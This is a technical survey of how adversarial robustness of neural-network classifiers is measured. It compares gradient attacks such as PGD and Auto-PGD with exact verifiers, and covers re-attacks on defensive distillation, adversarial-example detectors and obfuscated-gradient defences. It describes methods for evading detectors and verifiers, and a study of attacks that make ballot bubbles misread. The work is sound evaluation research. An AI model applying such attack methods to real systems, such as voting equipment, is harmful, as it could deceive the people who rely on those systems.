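On small networks, verifiers can find the minimum distance to an adversarial example, which shows how much an attack overestimated it. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this for the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. They used an MNIST network with 97% accuracy and fewer than 100 hidden units, and an adversarially trained version of it. For ten images and all nine wrong labels of each, they ran the attack and then used the verifier Reluplex to search for closer adversarial examples until they knew the minimum distance to within 0.001.

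In the runs that finished, the closest adversarial examples under the l-infinity measure were on average 11.6% closer than those from the attack, on both networks. For the adversarially trained network, the attack's examples were at a mean distance of 0.211, while the closest were at 0.193. A tester relying on the attack with a budget of 0.2 would wrongly count an image with these two distances as robust.

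Carlini and colleagues take the small average gap as evidence that gradient attacks are close to optimal. However, they also found many cases in which the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. If the attack did badly for one wrong label of an image, it often did badly for others. In the worst cases, gradient descent had initially moved away from the closest adversarial example. Taking a small step towards that example before the search fixed this, but random steps didn't help much, which fits the evidence that random restarts often repeat the same failure.

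The averages also omit unfinished runs. Reluplex timed out on 52 of the 90 cases for the undefended network and on nine for the adversarially trained one. The attack may have done worse on these cases.

The attack's error hardly affected the comparison between the two networks. In 35 cases where verification finished for both, adversarial training raised the mean distance to the closest adversarial example from 0.042 to 0.18 as measured by the attack, and from 0.039 to 0.165 as measured by the proofs. Both are increases by a factor of slightly over four. The proofs also showed that adversarial training had brought the closest adversarial example nearer in seven of these cases.

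Tjeng and colleagues tested PGD itself on the full MNIST test set at fixed perturbation budgets. For five combinations of network and budget, their verifier determined, for every image, whether any allowed change would make the network misclassify it. In the table below, "true error" is the share of images the network misclassifies under some allowed change. "Missed" is the share of breakable images, among those initially classified correctly, on which PGD failed, calculated from the other columns.

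| Training method | Budget | Clean error | Error under PGD | True error | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable bounds | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| PGD examples | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Provable bounds | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Provable bounds | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Provable bounds | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a budget of 0.1, PGD overstated robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. At 0.4, PGD estimated it at 60.78%, but the true figure was 51.02%. That budget is extreme, because it is close to 0.5, where the test becomes meaningless.

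To find out which adversarial examples PGD misses, Tjeng and colleagues grouped images by the distance to their closest adversarial example and ran PGD once on each image from a random start. PGD almost always succeeded when that distance was small, and its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the budget. Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only from starting points where gradient ascent leads to an adversarial example. If the closest one is near the edge of the allowed region, there is usually little room for others, so few starting points lead to any.

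PGD ran from a single start in this analysis, which makes it a weak attack, so restarts or a targeted loss might have found some of the adversarial examples it missed. The networks are also unusual, because training on provable bounds leaves few ReLUs unstable. In one of them, an average of only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs were unstable at a budget of 0.1, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. When the same architecture was trained on PGD examples instead, 546 were unstable, verification took 136 seconds per image, and the verifier left many images undecided. Exact answers therefore come mostly from networks that are easy to verify, and PGD's miss rate on other networks could be higher or lower.

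### What the gap between attack and proof reveals

Even when a verifier is too slow to settle every image, the gap between accuracy under attack and verified accuracy limits how many failures the attack can have missed. On the MNIST model of Zhang and colleagues (2020), AutoAttack leaves 93.96% accuracy and the verified accuracy is 93.32%, so the attack missed at most 64 of the 10,000 test images. It found 604 of at most 668 failures, or at least 90%, counting images the model gets wrong without any change.

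A wide gap is much less informative. Three of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks had almost the same gap, about 23 points, between the error that PGD found and the upper bound from earlier proofs:

| Network and budget | Error under PGD | True error | Upper bound from earlier proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network, 0.3 | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 41.98% |
| Small convolutional network, 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
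| Network with one hidden layer, 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 34.77% |

On the large convolutional network, PGD's misses account for about 4.5 points of the gap, and the earlier proof's failure to certify safe images accounts for about 18. On the small network, the figures are 9.8 and 13.5 points. A tester who knew only the PGD error and the earlier proof's result would have seen nearly the same gap on both networks, and could not have known that PGD missed about twice as many images on the small network as on the large one.

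For the network with one hidden layer, it is still unclear how much of the gap comes from adversarial examples that PGD missed, because 16.45% of the images remained undecided. The earlier method had certified 372 of these images, so combining the two methods' results puts the true error between 14.36% and 27.09%. The examples PGD missed therefore account for between 2.9 and 15.6 percentage points of the gap.

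Tjeng and colleagues also tried to make this network easier to verify by setting the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and 25% in its second to zero. This left the clean error almost unchanged at 4.22%, while the bounds on the true error moved from 14.36–30.81% to 15.03–18.26%. Most of the change was in the upper bound, so the original gap may have come mainly from safe images that couldn't be proven safe. But this result doesn't settle the original network's undecided images, because changing the weights produced a different network.

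On CIFAR-10, the verifier showed that the true error of a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs was between 77.29% and 77.60% at a budget of 8/255. PGD had found errors on 76.52% of the images, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 1.1% of them. But the network already misclassified 72.93% of the unaltered images, so this result is weak evidence of how much attacks miss on accurate models.

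### Hidden adversarial examples and false proofs

Because PGD's success dropped sharply near the edge of the budget, Tjeng and colleagues suggested that someone could train networks to have many adversarial examples there, so that the networks would appear robust without being so. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks much like these to test verifiers. They planted ten adversarial examples in each of 26 small networks, whose inputs had only 10, 25 or 75 numbers. Each planted example changed every input value by 98–100% of the budget.

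The training loss had two conflicting terms. The first trained the network to misclassify the planted points, but only by a narrow margin, because attacks found clear errors more easily. The second was adversarial training against PGD with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps. It reused perturbations from up to 300 recent rounds so that the network would not lose the robustness it had already learned.

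Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted examples. The misclassified regions around the planted examples were extremely thin. On two networks where they measured the distance, the planted examples were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified input, compared with perturbation budgets of 0.5 and 0.2.

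This is strong evidence that heavy computation and varied attacks do not guarantee finding adversarial examples, even when inputs have only ten numbers. It reveals little about how often attacks miss adversarial examples in ordinary networks, because the training was designed to defeat PGD and the benchmark keeps only the examples that no attack found.

Zhou and colleagues also used the hidden examples to test four verifiers, and three of them falsely certified images that had a planted adversarial example. On one network with nine such images, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each certified all nine in one of their modes. Both relied on the same software package, which handled a type of pooling layer incorrectly until its developers fixed the error. The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, certified 29 of 30 such images on three other networks, for reasons that remain unclear.

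Verified accuracy is a lower bound only if the verifier's code is correct. Comparing verifiers is a weak safeguard when they share components, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did. An attack could expose a false proof by finding an adversarial example, but attacks are most likely to fail on the hard images. In VNN-COMP 2023, a competition for verifiers, Marabou reported that it had proved every case in a benchmark for which no participant had found an adversarial example, but this later turned out to be wrong.

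The verifiers also left many cases undecided. Zhou and colleagues included 260 inputs without planted adversarial examples, and no attack found one for any. Given up to 100 seconds per input, the best verifier proved 47.5% of these inputs safe on networks with one convolutional layer and 32.5% on networks with two.

The competition has since adopted this kind of test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes synthetic tasks on a simple network. Every task has an adversarial example, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug, and some tasks are designed to make that example hard for PGD to find. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) adds a small residual network. Both reports note that benchmarks typically still lack known answers for their hardest cases, so a claimed proof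 is hard to check when no verifier can refute it. Some verifiers produce proofs that a separate program can check, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this method is specific to each verifier and cannot test most others.

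## Controlled experiments on attack settings

Exact verification is mostly limited to small or specially trained networks. For larger ones, researchers can keep the model and test images fixed and change one setting of the attack. The true robust accuracy then stays the same, so if measured accuracy falls from 70% to 40%, the first measurement was at least 30 percentage points too high.

### Logit pairing

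Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed defences that train a network to give similar logits to both images in a pair. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) pairs an image with an adversarial example made from it. Clean logit pairing (CLP) pairs unaltered images with each other, and a related method, logit squeezing (LSQ), penalises large logits. CLP and LSQ take little compute because they need no attacks during training. Kannan and colleagues reported that ALP raised accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%.

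A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. They used the same budget of 16/255 and the same goal of making the model output a randomly chosen wrong label. The released test code ran PGD for 20 steps, and raising this to 100 was enough to lower accuracy considerably. Their own version of PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model give the chosen wrong label for 98.6% of the images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

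At this budget, an undefended network also had an accuracy of about 0%. Attacks on the ALP network needed more steps to converge, and plots of its loss around test images were sometimes bumpier, with a dip close to the image. ALP had therefore slowed the attacks without making the network more robust.

However, the drop from 27.9% to 0.6% isn't a controlled comparison. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased models.

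Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran the controlled comparison in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained CLP and LSQ networks themselves, because no official ones were available, and attacked each one with many combinations of step size and number of steps. They then added restarts. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images with a budget of 0.3.

| Training method | Clean | 40 steps of 0.01, one run | 200 steps of 0.2, one run | 200 steps of 0.2, 10,000 runs |
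|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLP | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| LSQ | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary with ALP | 98.5% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with ALP | 98.4% | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Mądry and colleagues had used 40 steps of size 0.01 as one of their settings for MNIST, and many papers had adopted their defaults as a strong test. This attack overstated the LSQ network's robust accuracy by at least 65.6 points. Taking more and larger steps lowered accuracy by 31.6 points, but the table doesn't show how much each change contributed because both were made at once. The last column changes only the number of runs, which lowered accuracy by another 34 points.

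The same changes lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 7.2 points. An attack that closely estimates one model's robustness can therefore give a very inaccurate estimate for another, even if the two have the same architecture and data.

To see why restarts mattered so much, Mosbach and colleagues recorded the final loss of 10,000 runs for single images on the CLP network. For some images, only a few starting points led to a cross-entropy loss above 2.3. At that value the right label's probability is 10%, so at least one of the other nine labels must be as probable. The search took two million gradient steps per image (10,000 runs of 200 steps), 50,000 times as many as the default attack.

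Another type of attack would have revealed only part of the error. SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, left the LSQ network at 54.1%.

The settings also changed which networks looked best. On MNIST, adding ALP to adversarial training seemed to raise robust accuracy by 1.4 points under the default attack, but lowered it by 2.3 points under the strongest one. The reversal was larger on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255. Under ten steps of 2/255, the LSQ network had 27.0% accuracy, the highest of the eight networks tested, and an adversarially trained network had 16.0%. Under 400 steps of 4/255 with 100 runs, the LSQ network had 1.7% and the adversarially trained network had 6.7%.

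Mosbach and colleagues also tested an ALP model that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 31.8% against an attack with ten steps of 2/255, 10.0% against one with 400 steps of 4/255, and 3.6% against 100 runs of the second attack. All three figures come from the same model, so they avoid the problem with the earlier ImageNet comparison.

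CLP and LSQ thus gave almost no real robustness, but the evidence on ALP is less clear. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with ALP kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for one trained half on adversarial examples. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether ALP had made the network more robust or had only distorted the loss in a way their attacks failed to overcome.

### Steps too small to reach the edge

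A poor step size can even make PGD weaker than FGSM, its one-step predecessor. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) observed this in a small neural network that classifies computer-network traffic as benign or malicious. They scaled every input feature to a standard deviation of 1, attacked the network at ten budgets from 0 to 0.30, and averaged its accuracy over this range. PGD always took ten steps.

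| Attack | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.3% |
| PGD, step size 0.005 | 77.6% |
| PGD, step size 0.01 | 76.1% |
| PGD, step size 0.02 | 72.4% |
| PGD, step size 0.05 | 67.9% |
| PGD, step size 0.10 | 67.4% |

They attribute PGD's poor result at their default step size of 0.01 to the projection, which clips steps at the edge of the allowed region. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget, whereas FGSM always goes to the edge. Ten steps of 0.05 are enough to reach the edge at every budget, and PGD was stronger than FGSM at step sizes of 0.05 and above.

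Rajhans and Khawarev recommend setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. A feature that starts at its original value then reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all ten steps. For the largest budget, this rule gives a step size of 0.03, but the two larger step sizes in the table produced the strongest attacks overall.

Better settings can't help an attack that gets no gradient. Rajhans and Khawarev also attacked XGBoost, a classifier that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Its output is constant within small regions of the input and jumps between them, so a slight change to a feature usually has no effect. ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from such changes, lowered average accuracy on phishing web addresses only from 98.1% to 98.0%. Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients, lowered it to 36.2%.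 In a separate test, increasing ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 left accuracy unchanged at 92.0%.

### How large logits remove the gradient

Rounding can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish when a model is very confident. In this gradient, the right label's logit has weight p − 1, where p is that label's probability, and each wrong label's logit has a weight equal to that wrong label's probability.

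Suppose a model gives three labels the logits (2, 1, 0), and the first label is right. Then

p = e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665

and 1 − p is 0.335. Multiplying all logits by 10 or 100 makes the model far more confident:

| Logits | 1 − p, exact | 1 − p, single precision | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.335 | 0.335 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | −10 | −0.5 |
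| 200, 100, 0 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0 | −100 | −0.5 |

In single precision, a standard 32-bit number format in deep learning, neighbouring values just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The computer therefore rounds p to exactly 1 once 1 − p is below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which happens when the highest logit leads the next by about 17. In the example, multiplying the original logits by 18 would be enough.

From that point on, the gradient has no term for lowering the right label's logit. It still has terms for raising the wrong ones, because single precision spaces numbers much more finely near 0 than near 1. Yu and Xu (2023) calculate in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* that the largest wrong-label weight also becomes zero when the lead exceeds about 103. The whole gradient is then zero, so PGD stays at its starting point. In double precision (64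 bits), this happens at a lead of about 744.

The sign rule still works when gradients are tiny but not zero. Gowal and colleagues found it more efficient than Adam on some networks with sigmoid units, whose slope is close to zero for large inputs.

The margin loss avoids the problem because it contains no exponentials. However, its value grows with the logits, so Croce and Hein note that extreme scaling could in principle still mask its gradient. Their DLR loss is the margin loss divided by another difference of logits, so the scale cancels out:

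DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the correct label's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits (2, 1, 0), with the first label correct, the DLR is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the result either. As with the margin loss, a positive DLR means the model is wrong.

Yu and Xu's MIFPE loss (short for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors") keeps the cross-entropy formula but first divides all logits by the gap between the two highest. It treats this gap as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example, this division turns all three rows back into (2, 1, 0), so 1 − p is always 0.335.

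### The same attack with different losses

Croce and Hein showed how the scale of the logits affects PGD, using a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). They ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss after dividing the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had little effect. Rescaling alone made the attack much more effective. Yu and Xu plotted the gap between this model's highest and second-highest logits and found values in the thousands, mostly far above the limit of 103. On two other defended models, the gap stayed below 10.

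Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, measured the size of the error. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 30 models, keeping the step sizes and momentum the same and changing only the loss. The table gives accuracy under attack for four of the CIFAR-10 models, and its last column gives the result of AutoAttack, which uses far more steps. MMA and YOPO are variants of adversarial training.

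| Model | Clean | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon et al. | 81.30% | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 39.77% |
| Carmon et al. | 89.69% | 61.60% | 60.47% | 60.67% | 59.73% | 59.53% |
| YOPO | 87.20% | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
| MMA | 83.28% | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 39.76% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered measured robust accuracy by 39 points on the model by Atzmon and colleagues, bringing it close to AutoAttack's result. The same replacement changed measured robust accuracy by only about one point on the model by Carmon and colleagues, and a change of that size is more typical.

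The margin loss isn't always better than cross-entropy. Under an l-infinity limit, it produced a stronger attack on 12 of 15 CIFAR-10 models but a weaker one on the other three and on all five MNIST models. The MIFPE loss did better than cross-entropy on 29 of the 30 models and worse by 0.02 points on the remaining one. This is encouraging, but the loss's own developers ran the test, and they used a single random seed.

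Changing the loss barely helped against the MMA model. Accuracy stayed at or above 47% with every loss, so each attack missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack found for more than 7% of the test images. Something other than the loss, such as the starting points or the search rule, must have caused most of this error.

### Is rounding to blame on ordinary models?

Yu and Xu argue that rounding errors weaken attacks even when they are too small to make a model's gradients vanish. They scaled a model's logits so that the two highest differed by a fixed amount T, and found that PGD was strongest with T near 1. They also calculated that, for two labels, the relative error of the gradient is smallest when T is near 1.

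Yu and colleagues explain this by assuming that the rounding error has a fixed maximum size, so its relative effect is smallest when the gradient's weight is largest. For logits in the proportion 2 : 1 : 0, this weight is T · (1 − p). It is 0.335 at T = 1 and peaks at 0.338 near T = 1.15, so choosing the best T should make little difference. This matches their experiments, in which recalculating T at every step changed measured accuracy by at most 0.19 points compared with always using T = 1.

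However, one of Yu and Xu's experiments is evidence against rounding as the main cause. They repeated their attacks on a CIFAR-10 model with 16, 32 and 64 bits per number, and the model's accuracy under ordinary PGD hardly changed. Going from 32 to 64 bits makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller, so the attack should have become stronger if rounding had been limiting it. Yu and Xu conclude only that higher precision is not a practical remedy.

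Rescaling may instead help because it changes how much each wrong label contributes to the gradient. With logits (20, 10, 0), the third label's weight is 0.005% of the second's. Rescaling the logits to (2, 1, 0) raises this to 37%, so the attack also pushes towards the third label. This would fit another of Yu and Xu's results, in which attacks became stronger as more logits contributed to the gradient.

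### Ballots and undefended networks

Gradients can vanish in undefended networks. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They imagined a compromised printing company that produces ballots on which some bubbles look empty but count as marked. White-box attacks are realistic because current US guidelines for voting systems require vendors to publish how their machines classify bubbles.

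They trained six common types of model on scanned bubbles of 40 × 50 pixels. PGD, Auto-PGD and a version of PGD with momentum all failed on the three convolutional networks, which kept some accuracy even when the attacker could change the image without limit. This can't be real robustness, because such an attacker could replace an empty bubble with a filled one.

Mahmood and colleagues traced the failure to numerical instability, which made the computed gradients zero. A better step size doesn't fix this, since Auto-PGD failed too. They changed the loss instead, but couldn't use DLR directly because its denominator needs a third logit and their models had only two labels. Using the second-highest logit in its place would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, so the gradient would again be zero. They describe their modified loss as a form of Carlini and Wagner's.

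With this loss, the attacks worked on the digital images. Printing and scanning the ballots weakened the attacks considerably, but Mahmood and colleagues estimate that even a 5% success rate could change the result of some close races. They tested common classifiers, not the ones in actual voting machines, so their results don't show that any machine in use is vulnerable.

### Auto-PGD's rule for the step size

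Auto-PGD, by Croce and Hein, starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the allowed region in one move, and each move also keeps part of the previous one as momentum. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack didn't halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

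After halving, the search returns to the point with the highest loss so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If only 15 of the first 22 steps (68%) raised the loss, the step size falls from 2ε to ε. If 17 did (77%), it stays at 2ε unless the second condition applies later.

The first condition detects a search that alternates between two points, as PGD did from one starting point in the two-pixel example. Both points have the same loss, so no step between them raises it.

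The long first interval gives the attack time to explore the allowed region, and the shorter intervals later let it refine its best result. The checkpoints depend on the total number of steps, so a run of 1,000 steps explores for longer than a run of 100. The longer run's loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. By contrast, when Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on several robust models, the loss levelled off too early with all seven step sizes they tried.

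Croce and Hein say that the number of steps is the only setting Auto-PGD leaves to the user. They chose the first step size, the momentum, the 75% threshold and the positions of the checkpoints in advance, so the attack can still fail on a model for which those choices are unsuitable.

One experiment compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. The six versions used three fixed step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), each with and without momentum. Auto-PGD outperformed the best of the six on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. Most of the models on which it did worse mask their gradients, and on those the extreme step size of 2ε worked best. Auto-PGD starts with that step size but reduces it when progress stalls.

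The table gives robust accuracy averaged over all 43 models. The fixed setting is momentum with a step size of ε/4, which was most often the best of the six settings.

| Loss | Best fixed setting overall | Auto-PGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 0.84 points |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 0.96 points |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 1.94 points |

A tester who tried all six versions on each model and kept the strongest result would have seen an even smaller average difference. Changing the loss mattered more than changing the step-size rule. With Auto-PGD, switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by 5.47 points.

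An average over 43 models gives little information about the worst case. A difference of 0.96 points could mean that every model's figure fell by about one point, or that one model's fell by 41 points and the rest stayed the same. The 39-point error on the model by Atzmon and colleagues would raise such an average by only 0.9 points.

Croce and Hein compared DLR with the margin loss across all their versions of PGD and found that the margin loss was up to 21% worse on a single model and never more than 5% better. But on all 30 models that Yu and colleagues tested, DLR produced a slightly weaker attack than the margin loss, usually by less than one point. DLR's main benefit is therefore protection against rare, large failures, and a test on typical models can miss it.

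### Targeting one wrong label at a time

Misleading local maxima can trap an attack even on a linear model, and Auto-PGD and the scale-free losses don't remove them. MultiTargeted, an attack by Gowal and colleagues, addresses one source of these maxima by targeting one wrong label at a time.

They proved that it always finds an adversarial example on a linear model if one exists, provided that it runs at least once for each wrong label and the set of allowed inputs is convex. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, and l-infinity and l2 limits both produce convex sets. The proof generalises their one-dimensional example, in which the difference between two logits had no misleading local maximum. In a more extreme version of that example, ordinary PGD with two random starts succeeds only 25% of the time.

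Ordinary PGD did worst on Gowal and colleagues' random linear models when the attacker could reach few wrong labels. They regard having few such labels as the mark of a good classifier, which suggests that ordinary PGD may overstate robustness more for better models.

The proof doesn't extend to deep networks in general, and Gowal and colleagues constructed examples in which ordinary PGD does better. Their results on trained networks are also mixed. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, MultiTargeted lowered accuracy to 53.07%, close to AutoAttack's 53.08%. On the public MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, it lowered accuracy to 88.36%, but carefully tuned ordinary PGD lowered it to 88.21%.

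To save time on datasets with many labels, Gowal and colleagues suggest targeting only the wrong labels with the highest logits on the original image. This removes the guarantee even for linear models, because the only reachable label may be one the tester left out.

When computation is limited, they recommend first tuning the optimiser, the loss and the step size with a single run, then using the remaining computation for restarts. On the LSQ network, a tester who followed this advice would have found much of the error early, since a single run with more and larger steps lowered the network's accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%.

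## Re-attacks on published defences

A re-attack takes a published defence, keeps its threat model, and looks for adversarial examples that the original test missed. If accuracy drops, the original figure was too high by at least that much. Running PGD with more steps and restarts was enough to break logit pairing, but other defences withstand ordinary PGD at any reasonable setting and fail only against an attack designed for them.

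### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed training two networks in turn. During training, both divide their logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. The second network learns from the first one's probabilities instead of from plain labels, and its logits give sensible probabilities only after division by T. At test time it skips the division, so its logits are about T times too large and it is extremely confident.

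Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to under 0.5%. They attributed the drop to the attack's gradients, which distillation had shrunk by a factor of 10³⁰.

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) repeated the experiment on MNIST with T = 100. The attack sets pixels to fully on or fully off, two at a time, and stops after changing 112 pixels. It picks the pair that most raises the target label's logit and lowers the other logits. It succeeded against the distilled network 0.45% of the time.

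They traced the failure to the way the attack scores pixels, which treats every change in a logit as equally important. If a wrong label's logit rises from −40 to −20, its probability stays close to zero, but the attack may still reject the pixel that caused the rise, even if that pixel also raises the target's logit from 10 to 20. Distillation makes such irrelevant changes much larger. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled network.

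Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by scoring pixels on the probabilities instead of the logits, and by dividing the logits by T first so that the gradients didn't vanish. They also simplified the scoring formula and changed one pixel at a time. Against distilled networks, the new attack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of images and changed about 36 pixels on average, less than 5% of the image. On an undefended network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. These results give no sign that distillation helped, but they don't show that it made networks easier to attack, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

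Carlini and Wagner reached 100% success on both distilled and ordinary networks with the attacks from their longer paper. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

### Ten detectors

A detector tries to recognise and reject adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly, so an attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector with the same image. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose such defences. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the defender trained it but has neither the finished detector nor the exact training data.

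Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against the first attacker. For example, a detector by Metzen and colleagues, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks such as FGSM on CIFAR-10. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of normal images. This attack was not designed to evade the detector, so the original 99% came only from testing against weak attacks.

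For the attacker with full knowledge, the main difficulty is to find a loss that covers both models. Let d be the detector's score, which is positive when it flags an image. Carlini and Wagner added one more logit to the classifier:

extra logit = (d + 1) · (highest ordinary logit)

If the highest ordinary logit is 10 and d is 0.3, the extra logit is 13 and the combined model outputs "adversarial". If d is −0.3, the extra logit is 7 and the combined model outputs the classifier's label. An existing attack can treat the combined model as a single network and aim for an ordinary wrong label. They chose this form because it is mostly linear, which makes it easier to balance the loss against the size of the change. They found that the most obvious loss often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

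With this loss they evaded Metzen and colleagues' detector completely. The mean l2 distance to an adversarial example rose from 0.169 to 0.227, but the images still looked identical to the originals. Grosse and colleagues' detector, which adds an extra class for adversarial examples, caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST that were made without knowledge of the defence. A direct attack on the same model succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than on an undefended network. An attacker who had to train a copy of the model on separate data still succeeded 98% of the time.

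Some detectors relied on quirks of the data. One checked for unusual values in the last principal components of an image, the directions in which normal images vary least. On MNIST these directions consist almost entirely of border pixels, which are nearly always black in real digits, and typical attacks lighten them slightly. An attacker can leave the border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner also found no such difference between normal and adversarial images on CIFAR-10.

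All ten detectors failed against attacks designed for them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The best detector compares an image's internal representation with those of training images. On MNIST, it raised the mean distance between original and adversarial images from 2.05 to 3.81, where people start to notice the changes.

### Obfuscated gradients

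Most of the detectors still had gradients that an attacker could use. Many defences published over the next year did not. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design. They distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The cause may be an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding, or numerical instability.
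- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices while classifying an image. The gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as running an image through a network many times. Each stage multiplies the gradient by another factor, and a hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰.

Their remedy for shattered gradients is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes: a forward pass that computes the output, and a backward pass that works out the slopes. BPDA runs the real defence in the forward pass and replaces the troublesome part with a smooth stand-in only in the backward pass. Many defences first clean the image with some function g and then classify the result with f. The cleaned image resembles the original, so the simplest stand-in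 for g is a function that changes nothing:

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, measured at g(x)

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of ten brightness levels, and the classifier errs if one particular pixel is above 102 after rounding. The pixel starts at 100, and the attacker may change it by up to eight levels. The defence's true gradient is zero, because 100 and 101 both round to 100. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) instead uses the classifier's gradient at the rounded value, which points towards a brighter pixel. With steps of three levels, the pixel first moves to 103, which still rounds to 100. It then moves to 106, which rounds to 110, and the classifier errs.

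An attacker who had left out the rounding in both passes would have stopped at 103 and wrongly assumed that the attack had worked. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing a component in both passes failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. BPDA's slopes are only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

For random defences they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. If t is a random transformation of the image, then

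gradient of E[f(t(x))] = E[gradient of f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ gradient of f(tᵢ(x))

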